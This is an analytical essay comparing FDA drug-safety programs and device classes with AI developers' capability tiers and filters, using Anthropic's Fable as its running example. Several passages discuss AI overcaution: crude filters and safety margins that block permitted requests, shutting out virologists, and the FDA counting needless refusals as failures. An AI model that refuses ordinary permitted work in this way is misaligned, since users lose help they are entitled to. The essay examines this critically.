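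A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) may require only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. To impose the stricter "elements to assure safe use" (ETASU), the FDA has to find that a drug works but is so dangerous that the agency would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw approval. If the FDA first approved the drug without ETASU, it also has to find that milder measures are not enough.

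In law, then, the alternative to a restricted drug is no drug. Patients are better off with a drug under even a burdensome restriction than without it, just as most users were better off with Fable and its crude filter than with no Fable. But this comparison is misleading when a lighter restriction would prevent the same harm, so the law also limits the burden directly.

The FDA can choose from six kinds of "elements to assure safe use" (ETASU). Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues describe most of them in *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023).

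| The FDA may require that | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers have special training, experience or certification | Clozapine, until 2025 |
| Pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug have special certification | Riociguat, for high blood pressure in the lungs |
| Patients receive the drug only in certain settings | Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, at certified infusion centers |
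| Patients show evidence that they can use the drug safely | Thalidomide, with a negative pregnancy test |
| Patients undergo monitoring | Sodium oxybate, for narcolepsy, with a check after three months |
| Patients join a registry | Vigabatrin, for severe epilepsy |

### The burden test

Subsection (f)(2) contains the burden test. Each restriction has to fit the specific serious risk on the drug's label. Given that risk, it must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", particularly for people with serious or life-threatening diseases, people with functional limitations, and people who have trouble getting health care, such as those in rural areas. It also has to minimize the burden on the health system, as far as practicable, by following the rules for other drugs with similar risks and working with existing drug distribution systems. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA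 has to publish an explanation of how it will reduce the risk.

The law does not quantify "unduly". The limit depends on the risk, so a weekly blood test could be acceptable for a drug that sometimes kills but excessive for one that causes rashes.

The list of vulnerable patients matters because an average can hide their losses. Suppose a required test takes 20 minutes for 95% of patients and four hours for the other 5%, who live far from a laboratory. The average is 31 minutes, which sounds tolerable, but some of the rural patients will probably give up the drug. Similarly, an AI filter with a low overall block rate can still shut out virologists.

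The law is weaker on measuring burden. A company's assessments must cover how well each part of its program meets the safety goals, but the law does not specifically require an estimate of how many patients go without the drug because of the program. The FDA must ask patients, doctors and pharmacists about the burden and periodically evaluate it for at least some programs. Even so, patients who never joined a registry are much harder to count than those who did.

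### Reviews and generic competitors

The maker of a brand-name drug has to assess its REMS within 18 months of the program's approval, again within three years, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments, and it can end the schedule after three years if the company has the drug's risks under control. Regardless of this schedule, the program continues until the FDA changes or removes it, although the company can propose either at any time.

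The company may have a reason not to. A generic manufacturer usually has to show that its copy is equivalent to the original, which requires samples of the original. If a REMS restricts who may buy the drug, the original manufacturer can use the program as an excuse not to sell those samples to its competitor. Delaying a cheaper rival by a year could easily be worth more to the company than the program costs to run.

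The law forbids companies to use a drug's safety restrictions (ETASU) to block or delay the approval of a generic, and it lets the FDA change a program to accommodate one. Companies still have an incentive to keep restrictions that hold off competitors, and a company that profits from a restriction is a poor judge of whether patients still need it.

### How well the programs work

Six years after Congress passed the law, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, could not tell whether the programs made drugs safer. The inspector general's report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), counted 199 programs the FDA approved from 2008 to 2011, 99 of which were still in force in 2012. The inspector general also examined companies' assessments of 49 programs. Nearly half of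 the assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for, and 10 were late.

The FDA judged that 7 of the 49 programs had met all their goals. Missing data can make it impossible to tell whether a program met its goals, so the other 42 did not necessarily fail. The FDA also had no reliable method for measuring whether a program worked.

Part of the problem was that the FDA had no legal power to require the data it needed to judge whether a REMS was working. It could seek penalties of up to $250,000 from a company for each violation of a REMS, but it could only request these data. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to require them. The inspector general's office marked this recommendation as implemented in March 2025, twelve years later, though that shows only that the FDA sought the power.

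The number of programs grew from 63 in May 2023 to 73 in January 2025. Since then, the FDA has ended the programs for clozapine and for several drugs that treat high blood pressure in the lungs. *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States* notes that the agency has also ended the programs for a group of cell therapies for cancer. The FDA has added a program for iberdomide, a new myeloma drug.

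Studies of individual programs have found mixed results, including for opioid programs, which are the closest comparison with AI misuse. Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues summarize research on fast-acting fentanyl, which the FDA restricted to patients already tolerant to opioids. Five years into the program, 34% of surveyed prescribers had prescribed it inappropriately. Yet a study of older Americans' prescriptions found a sustained fall in the share that went to patients not known to be tolerant. Both findings could be right, because the program could have reduced inappropriate prescribing and still left a lot of it.

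The program for long-acting opioids offered doctors training, but only 28% of prescribers took it between 2012 and 2016. Overdoses fell among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers could not separate the program's effect from that of other efforts against overdoses, and training that most prescribers skipped is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

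A randomized trial can give a clearer answer about one part of a program. Patients who take the abortion drug mifepristone have to read and sign an agreement form. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a trial in which patients who took a knowledge test after signing the form did no better than those who took it before seeing the form. Researchers could test many other required forms this way at little risk.

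Doctors' opinions are also mixed. Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed natalizumab, riociguat, sodium oxybate or vigabatrin. Most thought the program had little effect on their work because they would have taken the same precautions anyway. If so, it prevented little harm among their patients and mainly added paperwork. Some felt safer prescribing the drug because someone else was checking too.

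But 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centers, and several thought the programs were more useful to doctors who see only one or two such patients a year. Those doctors are also the most likely to give up on a restricted drug. One specialist said that an average gastroenterologist might refer the patient to a university hospital instead. The same rule can therefore protect patients from inexperienced doctors and make treatment harder to get for those who live far from a specialist.

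REMS requirements also burden pharmacies. In testimony for the National Center for Health Research, a former hospital pharmacist said that some REMS orders took an hour or more, and that a normal eight-hour shift could include more than 300 orders. At that pace, an ordinary order gets about a minute and a half, so an hour-long REMS order takes as much time as nearly 40 ordinary ones.

### How the United States came to restrict clozapine

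Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. In a trial of 268 such patients, symptom scores fell by an average of 16 points on clozapine and 5 points on an older drug, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine* (2025). But clozapine can also cause agranulocytosis, which the FDA calls severe neutropenia. Patients with this condition lose nearly all their neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacterial infections, and an ordinary infection can kill them if it isn't treated promptly.

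Doctors in Finland discovered the danger soon after the drug went on sale there. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) dates this to 1975 and gives 17 cases. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dates the Finnish launch to 1979 and gives 18 cases among 2,000 patients. The later date must be wrong, because the first paper cites a 1977 medical paper on the cases. Concern about agranulocytosis had also already ended the first application to sell clozapine in Japan in 1975, as *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui-Furukori, 2026) notes. Both papers on the Finnish cases report eight deaths, which is 0.4% of patients if there were about 2,000.

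Several countries withdrew clozapine. The FDA approved it in 1989, after the manufacturer set up a system that required a blood test before treatment and weekly tests during treatment and for four weeks afterward. The schedule later eased to weekly tests for the first six months, tests every two weeks for the next six, and monthly tests after that.

In 2015, the FDA approved a single REMS for all manufacturers of clozapine. Doctors had to study the risk and pass a knowledge test, pharmacies needed certification, and patients had to register. A pharmacist could dispense the drug only after checking the patient's neutrophil count.

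In 2021, the program added a monthly form for each patient and moved to a new contractor, so doctors and pharmacies had to certify again. Callers overwhelmed the help line. Within days of the launch, the FDA announced that it would not object if pharmacists dispensed clozapine without the program's authorization, because problems with the program could interrupt treatment, and patients who suddenly stop the drug can relapse.

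Most doctors who prescribed clozapine still supported the rules. In a survey of 196 of them in 2022 and early 2023, Sarpatwari and colleagues found that 64% thought the advantages of certification outweighed its disadvantages, and 68% thought the same of the required blood tests. But 71% called the testing rule burdensome for patients, and 60% said it often delayed treatment. The survey left out doctors who had given up on clozapine, or never started prescribing it, because of the program, so its results probably make the program look better than it was.

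### Why the FDA removed the program

In September 2023, the FDA announced a full re-evaluation. All three standard assessment dates had passed by then, and the re-evaluation seems to have resulted more from the 2021 breakdown than from the assessment schedule.

The FDA asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now knew more about it, and how consistently they tested patients. It found that the risk was still greatest in the first months and never disappeared, but that doctors understood it much better and that guidelines and medical training had improved. Clozapine was no safer, but the case for the program had weakened because the program now added less to what doctors would do anyway.

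At a joint meeting in November 2024, two advisory committees voted 14 to 1 against keeping the program's requirements. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* describes testimony from clinicians, patients and caregivers that delays had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. Members generally wanted doctors to keep testing patients' blood, but saw no further need for the program to train doctors and collect the results.

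In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the program, and it formally ended the program on June 13. That August, the FDA (2025) explained that it still recommended that doctors test patients on the same schedule, but that pharmacists no longer had to see the result before dispensing the drug.

### The estimate of 400 suicides prevented

Schizophrenia carries a high risk of suicide, and the FDA has approved clozapine to reduce it. De Leon and colleagues estimate that treating 10,000 more patients could prevent about 400 suicides and cause one to three deaths from agranulocytosis. They assume that 5% of people with schizophrenia eventually die by suicide and that clozapine prevents 80% of these deaths:

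10,000 × 5% × 80% = 400

The analysis uses two observed rates for deaths from agranulocytosis. Among 6,488 US patients followed for up to 23 years, two died with severe neutropenia, or about 3 per 10,000. In Japan, two of 25,214 registered patients died of agranulocytosis, or about 1 per 10,000.

The 80% figure comes from observational data, so it may partly reflect who takes clozapine. Patients who can keep up with weekly blood tests may be more stable, or have more help from family, than those who cannot. The tests also brought patients into regular contact with clinicians, and that contact alone may have prevented some suicides.

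De Leon and colleagues cite a manufacturer's study of deaths in the early 1990s, in which suicide accounted for 12% of deaths among current clozapine users and 30% among people who had stopped at least 15 weeks earlier. Clozapine may have protected current users against suicide, but people may also have stopped taking it because they were already getting worse.

A randomized trial that avoids most of this problem assigned 956 patients at high risk of suicide to clozapine or to olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Over two years, 24% of the clozapine group and 32% of the olanzapine group attempted suicide, were hospitalized to prevent it, or died by suicide. That is a reduction of a quarter, far less than 80%. The trial is only a rough guide to deaths, because it combined them with much more common events, and patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

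The 5% may also be too high for people who start clozapine. Many suicides occur in the first years of schizophrenia, and patients usually have to try two other drugs before clozapine. In the research behind the 5% figure, the rate was 5.6% in groups followed from the start of the illness and 1.8% in groups followed from a later point. But people whose illness resists treatment may have a higher risk than others. The table shows how much the result depends on these two assumptions, treating the trial's 25% as if it applied to deaths.

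| Lifetime suicide risk | Reduction from clozapine | Suicides prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 400 |
| 1.8% | 80% | 144 |
| 5% | 25% | 125 |
| 1.8% | 25% | 45 |

Even these figures assume that patients keep taking the drug. De Leon and colleagues elsewhere assume that 35% stop within four years.

A more basic problem with the death rates is that doctors were testing these patients' blood under mandatory programs. Japan has some of the strictest rules and requires patients to start clozapine in a hospital. De Leon and colleagues cite its very low death rate as a reason to relax those rules, but the rules may be part of why the rate is so low. Each rate is also based on only two deaths. By a standard calculation, the true US rate could be from about 0.4 to 11 per 10,000.

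The deaths in Finland give a rough idea of the danger without routine testing. Eight deaths among 2,000 patients would be 40 per 10,000, about 13 times the later US rate. Doctors there did not yet know what to look for, so the death rate without mandatory tests would probably be lower today.

With blood testing, the case for treating more people with clozapine holds even in the most pessimistic row of the table, because the 45 suicides prevented far exceed 3 deaths, or even 11. At the original Finnish death rate, the benefit in that row would almost disappear. The estimate therefore supports wider use of clozapine but not giving up blood tests.

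It also leaves out clozapine's other dangers, such as heart inflammation and seizures. In *The Safety of 12-Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long-Term Clozapine Patients*, Taylor, Gee and colleagues (2025) followed 1,025 British patients who had taken the drug for an average of ten years. None of the 42 who died had agranulocytosis, but 22 of the deaths involved respiratory disease. Taylor and colleagues consider pneumonia a much more important cause of clozapine-related death than agranulocytosis, though some of these patients might have died of pneumonia without the drug.

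Their study also suggests a narrower restriction. The patients had blood tests every 12 weeks instead of every four, and none developed agranulocytosis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the usual rate for long-term patients the researchers would have expected only one or two cases, and the chance of seeing none would have been between 17% and 35%. A better argument for narrowing the restriction is that neutrophils can fall from normal to almost zero in two weeks, so even monthly tests would usually miss the decline. Taylor and colleagues regard the early tests as clearly lifesaving, but for long-term patients they would replace routine testing with instructions to get a blood test promptly whenever a fever develops.

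### What happened after the program ended

Preusch and colleagues examined the health records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. They compared the months before March 2025 with the months from March 2025 on, which began just after the FDA's announcement. A person-month is one person observed for one month.

| Monthly average | Before | After |
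|---|---|---|
| New clozapine patients per 10,000 person-months | 9.86 | 14.99 |
| New clozapine patients | 154 | 140 |
| Patients who had not yet taken clozapine | 157,320 | 102,989 |
| All patients on clozapine | 9,503 | 7,682 |
| Share of patients on clozapine | 6% | 7% |

The rate of new prescriptions rose by about half. It climbed gradually, with no jump when the policy changed, and reached 26.45 in April 2026. A slow rise is plausible because doctors who have avoided a drug for years are unlikely to start prescribing it as soon as a form is no longer required.

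The rest of the table makes the increase less convincing. The number of new clozapine patients fell slightly, and the rate rose because the number of other patients in the records fell by about a third, mostly after late 2025. If people on clozapine see doctors more often than other patients, they would be more likely to remain in the records, and the rate could rise without any change in prescribing. Preusch and colleagues warn that the shrinking population may have affected the size of the increase. They also had no comparison group, such as patients starting a drug whose rules had not changed, so other trends could explain part of the increase.

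Between 20% and 30% of people with schizophrenia have the treatment-resistant form and might benefit from clozapine. Only 6% were taking it before the FDA ended the program, which left a gap of 14 to 24 percentage points between actual and possible use. Even if the FDA's decision caused the whole rise from 6% to 7%, it closed only one of those points. Someone who blamed the program for the whole gap would then have overestimated its effect by a factor of 14 to 24. The effect may still grow, since the data cover only 14 months after the change.

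Differences between places also suggest that the program was only part of the problem. From 2015 to 2020, clozapine use among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, varied up to nine-fold between states, even though the federal rules were the same in every state. Finland, where the eight patients died, had the highest use in a 2014 comparison of 17 countries. Doctors may avoid clozapine because they have little experience with it or fear its side effects, and patients may not want frequent blood tests, which the FDA still recommends. In a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses who can prescribe, only about a fifth said they were likely to prescribe clozapine after the program ended.

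An estimate of the usefulness lost to a restriction will usually be too high if it counts everyone who might benefit from the drug or AI model. If few virologists use Fable, its filter may be the main reason, but some would not have used it even without the filter.

A small increase in use can still be worthwhile. For every 100,000 people with schizophrenia, an increase of one percentage point puts 1,000 more on clozapine. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, this would prevent between 4 and 40 suicides over their lifetimes. Removing the paperwork also saves time for patients and clinicians who already used the drug.

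The FDA has to weigh these gains against any deaths that follow if doctors test less carefully. About 147,000 Americans were taking clozapine in 2023. Suppose ending the program eventually adds 10,000 patients and prevents 45 suicides. Ending it would then cause more deaths than it prevented if deaths from agranulocytosis among all these patients rose from 3 per 10,000 to nearly 6. If it prevents 400 suicides, the death rate would have to rise to about 28 per 10,000.

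Preusch and colleagues counted prescriptions, not blood tests or deaths, so their study cannot show whether testing has declined. There is some reason to check, because both prescribing and testing changed when the FDA earlier stopped requiring liver tests for ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, according to *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement*.

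### Why thalidomide and isotretinoin remain restricted

The FDA has kept the programs for thalidomide and two related myeloma drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, because the drugs can cause severe birth defects. Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues report that patients who could become pregnant need two pregnancy tests before treatment, then weekly tests during the first month and a test every two to four weeks after that.

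In November 2026, the FDA told the manufacturers to make the programs less burdensome. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that some patients will be able to take pregnancy tests at home instead of visiting a clinic. Patients will no longer have to complete a survey before treatment, and women who cannot become pregnant will no longer have to repeat one every six months. The number of tests will stay the same, and a pharmacy will still need a confirmed negative result before it dispenses the drug. These changes come close to what the burden test requires, because they remove work that probably prevents few birth defects and keep the step that directly prevents exposure.

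The acne drug isotretinoin also causes birth defects, and its program, iPLEDGE, is changing in a similar way. In February 2026, the FDA (2026) approved home pregnancy tests during and after treatment if the prescriber agrees. Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. Dermatology Times (2026) describes the program as effective at reducing pregnancies during treatment but also a source of delays and frustration.

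Loosening even an unpopular rule can take years. The FDA notified isotretinoin manufacturers of the planned changes in November 2023, then delayed them from August to November 2026 so that the companies could test the updated computer system (FDA, 2026). In the meantime, it chose not to enforce some pregnancy-testing rules. Anthropic needed only about two months to narrow Fable's biology filter, partly because it did not have to coordinate with rival companies, thousands of pharmacies and a regulator.

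Several differences help explain why the FDA ended clozapine's program but kept those for thalidomide and isotretinoin. One is that a clozapine patient faces the risk of agranulocytosis and also gets the benefit of treatment, so the patient can weigh one against the other. With thalidomide and isotretinoin, the patient gets the benefit but a future child may bear the harm. A dangerous AI model is more like these two drugs in this respect, because the people it would hurt if misused are mostly not its users.

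Requiring a negative pregnancy test before each prescription can prevent fetal exposure, while a clozapine blood test can only detect harm that has already begun. Doctors can order the blood test and act on the result without a national database. Clozapine's program also burdened every patient, including people whose severe mental illness made paperwork and appointments especially difficult, while pregnancy testing applies only to those who could become pregnant.

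The risk of birth defects does not by itself justify a permanent restriction. In April 2025, the FDA ended similar programs for ambrisentan and several related drugs after a new analysis of two decades of human pregnancies. FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* explains that a warning on the label is now enough. There was much less doubt about thalidomide's harm to humans, because thousands of children had already been born with severe defects by the early 1960s. The reassuring data on ambrisentan and its relatives could come only from pregnancies that occurred despite the restrictions, so the FDA would have had much less evidence that it could safely end the programs if they had prevented every pregnancy.

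## Medical devices: controls that rise with risk

The FDA designs each drug's restrictions separately, but it sorts medical devices into classes that largely determine what a company must do before selling them. AI developers have built similar tiers for dangerous capabilities. The device system is 50 years old, and the FDA has moved enough devices between classes for an economist to measure some of the effects.

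### What each class requires

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* classifies medical devices by how much control they need. A device belongs in Class I if general controls are enough to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. These controls apply to all devices and include registering the factory and reporting serious injuries. A Class II device also needs special controls, such as a performance standard or a particular test. If general and special controls would not be enough, a device belongs in Class III if it supports life, is important to health or poses "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

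The examples in the table come from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*. The review times are 2018 averages from *Least Burdensome*, by Zalewski, Griffin and Woollett. The costs come from a 2010 survey of companies, cited by Rogers (2025) in *Regulating the Innovators*.

| Class | Example | Usual route to market | Review time | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
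| I | Tongue depressor | Registration, usually with no review | None | Small |
| II | Most artificial knees | 510(k) clearance, which requires substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | 4 months | $24 million |
| III | Heart valve | Premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence | 9 months | $75 million |

The costs include everything the companies attributed to FDA requirements, not just fees. Most of the 204 companies surveyed were young, and they reported that 510(k) clearance delayed their products by ten months, more than twice the official average. An experienced manufacturer probably spends less.

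### Weighing benefit against risk

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA weighs "any probable benefit to health" from a device against "any probable risk of injury or illness". It considers the people the device is meant for and the conditions of use on its label. An implant that kills 1% of patients could therefore be acceptable for people who would otherwise soon die, but not for people with mild symptoms.

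The law also limits how much evidence the FDA may demand. Since 1997, the agency has had to consider the "least burdensome" appropriate way for a company to show that its device works, and Congress extended the rule in 2012 and 2016. For instance, the FDA should not ask for a clinical trial if a laboratory test can show that a catheter won't kink. It must also consider whether data collected after the device goes on sale could answer some of its questions.

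This rule leaves the required level of safety unchanged. Unlike the burden test for drugs, it mainly protects companies, although patients benefit if devices reach them sooner. It is hard to tell how much time the rule saves. It applied to both premarket approval and 510(k) review from 2013 to 2018, but according to Zalewski and colleagues, the average time to a decision on premarket approval fell from 350 days to 272 over that period, while 510(k) decisions still took about four months.

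### How much risk patients will accept

To weigh a benefit against a risk, the FDA needs some idea of what the benefit is worth to patients. It sponsored a survey of 540 American adults with obesity that used a method called a discrete-choice experiment. Respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in features such as how much weight people lost, how long they kept it off, the side effects and the chance of dying.

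The choices show how much of one feature people will give up for another. Suppose respondents are equally likely to choose a device that takes off 5% of their weight with no risk of death and one that takes off 10% with a 1 in 10,000 risk. Then the extra five percentage points of weight loss are worth a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to them. In the actual results, relatively risk-tolerant respondents would accept that risk for a device that took off about 10% of their body weight for five years.

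In January 2015, the FDA used the survey when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical signals to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 patients, those with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than those whose implant was switched off. The trial's target had been 10 points, but the FDA cited the survey as evidence that some patients would accept the device's risks for that much weight loss. The agency also had 18-month data and the support of an advisory committee, so the survey may not have been decisive.

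The FDA can approve a device that only risk-tolerant patients would choose, because everyone else can decline it. A survey about an AI filter would have to include the general public as well as users, because both face the risk of misuse. It would also have to ask about probabilities far smaller than 1 in 10,000, which most people find hard to judge.

### How a device changes class

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* (2012) explains that a device with no equivalent on the market goes into Class III automatically, whatever its risk. This is reasonable when nobody knows how a new device might fail, but it can force a harmless invention to take the $75 million route. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA through the De Novo process to put such a device in Class I or II, if they can show that lighter controls are enough.

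The FDA can also reclassify a whole type of device, on its own initiative or at a manufacturer's request. It moved soft contact lenses from Class III down to Class II in 1994, about a decade after deciding internally to do so. In 2016, after reports of serious injuries, it moved mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina up from Class II to Class III. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

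### Clearance by similarity

The FDA had cleared the mesh because it resembled older products. Critics say the 510(k) process lets harmful devices through because a device can be similar to a predecessor that nobody tested properly. Small differences can also add up. If each new version of an implant fails 10% more often than the last, a difference few trials would detect, the tenth new version will fail about 2.6 times as often as the original.

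In 2010, the manufacturer DePuy recalled about 93,000 metal hip implants after roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the version sold in the United States through its 510(k) process, without requiring a clinical trial. A year later, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, judged that process insufficient to assure safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that most critics misunderstand how the process works and why Congress designed it that way.

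Small additions can accumulate in the same way when an AI developer compares each new model only with its latest rivals. The developer could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed older one.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a class

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. If the two groups followed the same trend before the change, a difference that appears afterward is probably an effect of the change. The main analysis covers 12 types moved from Class III to Class II and 56 moved from Class II to Class I.

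| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but possibly by chance |
| New companies | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase starts from a low base. A typical device type attracted one new company every ten years before the change and about seven every ten years after it. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, the Brookings economist Fiedler reports that the number of new devices per type rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. The fall in prices is also uncertain. Rogers used an AI model to match devices to medical procedures, and when human experts do the matching, the fall is only about 13%.

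Rogers attributes the improvement in safety after a move to Class I mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company whose device had passed FDA review could often cite the review in its defense when injured patients sued. Manufacturers of Class I devices had no such defense, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved most, which fits this explanation because they have more to lose in court, while a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying full damages. In 2015, the FDA lowered the class of some devices whose manufacturers already lacked this defense, and the devices' safety did not change.

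The evidence is weaker for the riskier change, moving devices from Class III to Class II. Fiedler describes the earlier version's results on injuries as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". Only three of the 12 device types had usable data on how many procedures used them, so Rogers could not tell whether a rise in hospitalizations would mean more dangerous devices or just more patients. The FDA also chose device types it considered relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it lowered the class of an average heart implant.

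Older device types also tended to do better after their class was lowered, probably because manufacturers and doctors already knew how they failed. Rogers estimates that lowering the class makes injuries more serious on average only for device types younger than about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). These ages are rough, and when Rogers measures safety another way, the link with age for the move to Class I could be due to chance. But more than 80% of Class III types are already over 30 years old, so the FDA probably has many candidates for Class II.

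Rogers estimates the benefit of more innovation at roughly $53 million a year for each reclassified device type. If each death is valued at $12 million, five additional deaths a year would outweigh that benefit.

Lawsuits would be a weaker safeguard against AI misuse. A patient with a faulty hip implant knows who made it, but a company may never find out which model helped a hacker break into its network.

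### Changes to the rules for medical software and AI

The FDA can also relax its controls by choosing not to enforce them, without changing a product's class. On January 6, 2026, it revised its guidance on some software and wellness products. The National Law Review reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor. The agency also will not focus on wellness products that measure things like blood pressure or blood glucose if they meet certain criteria.

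This is much faster than reclassification, but outsiders have less chance to object. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes this large. The law firm Honigman considers the changes more modest, describing them in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* as more flexible in some areas but not "wholesale revisions".

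Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, is harder to fit into the system. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI. The agency published draft guidance in 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, and released a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

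The paper proposes rating each function on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the examples: advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain requires a trip to the emergency room is high-risk, even though both are only information. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says it is unclear how these ratings relate to the three classes.

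Under the proposal, a device could fail a test by refusing too many appropriate questions, and sending every patient to the emergency room would count as harm. An AI developer that applied the same standard would have to treat needless refusals as safety failures.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible checks, such as repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of real answers. This makes sense for a product that changes whenever its underlying model does. But Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, recalls in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has suggested such an exchange before and has been reluctant to make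 it in practice. The agency had received more than 500 comments on the paper by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Capability tiers for AI models

The tiers in AI developers' safety frameworks resemble device classes, but unlike the EU's AI Act, most of these frameworks contain tiers that the companies wrote for themselves. A developer places a model in a tier when tests suggest it has a particular dangerous skill. Anthropic uses two tiers for weapons and two for cyberattacks. The last column shows where the company placed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

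| Tier | What the model can do | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Reached |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Cyber Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack | Reached |
| Cyber Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations by itself, including new kinds of attack | Not reached, but getting closer |

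The controls are tied less strictly to the tier than they are for devices. Mythos 5.1 is only in the lower cyber tier, but Anthropic judged its hacking skills strong enough that it added filters before releasing the model to the public as Fable 5.1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, also has two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

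An AI company that sets the tiers also tests its own models and assigns them to tiers, so it has a financial reason to judge that a model falls just short of a higher tier. A medical device manufacturer can argue for a lower class, but the FDA decides which class the device belongs in.

It is also less clear how a model could move down a tier. A model keeps its skills, so if the tier depends only on skill, the model stays there even after free models catch up. The word "meaningful" gives Anthropic some discretion, because help that anyone can get elsewhere matters less. A developer can also remove a category from its framework, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion there. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, but the rival's release is not evidence that the skill has become safe.

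A better procedure could be modeled on the device system. An AI developer could set its criteria in advance and, when it loosens a control, publish its evidence and state which controls will remain.

### Vulnerability finding as a reclassification

Anthropic made a change of this kind for one skill, finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it classed searching for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find as high-risk and meant to block it. It classed searching for flaws that those models could find as low-risk, but the safety margin still blocked many of these requests.

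Under this rule, a kind of flaw moves to the low-risk category once other models can find it. The rule is hard to apply in practice, because a classifier has to act before anyone knows which flaws Fable will find, let alone whether another model could have found them.

Fable 5.1, released 84 days after Fable 5, has a rule that is easier to apply. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers usually receive. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code to their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The model is still not allowed to write exploits.

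Anthropic's test results give some support for separating these skills. In one test, models started from roughly 830 points in 228 open-source projects and tried to find a flaw and then exploit it. The last column counts the attempts that earned the highest score, in which a model took control of the program's operation.

| Model, with safeguards off | Found a flaw | Took control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
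| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The public could already use Opus 5 to search source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same probably added little danger. The gap was larger for exploits, with Mythos 5.1 taking control about four times as often as Opus 5. If the FDA were classifying these skills, it could reasonably move the search for flaws to a lower class and leave exploits where they were.

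The test counts how often a model found a flaw but does not measure how hard the flaw was to find, so it does not settle the matter. Anthropic had worried most about complex flaws that only top experts can usually identify. Mythos 5.1 could be better than Opus 5 at finding those and still get the same score.

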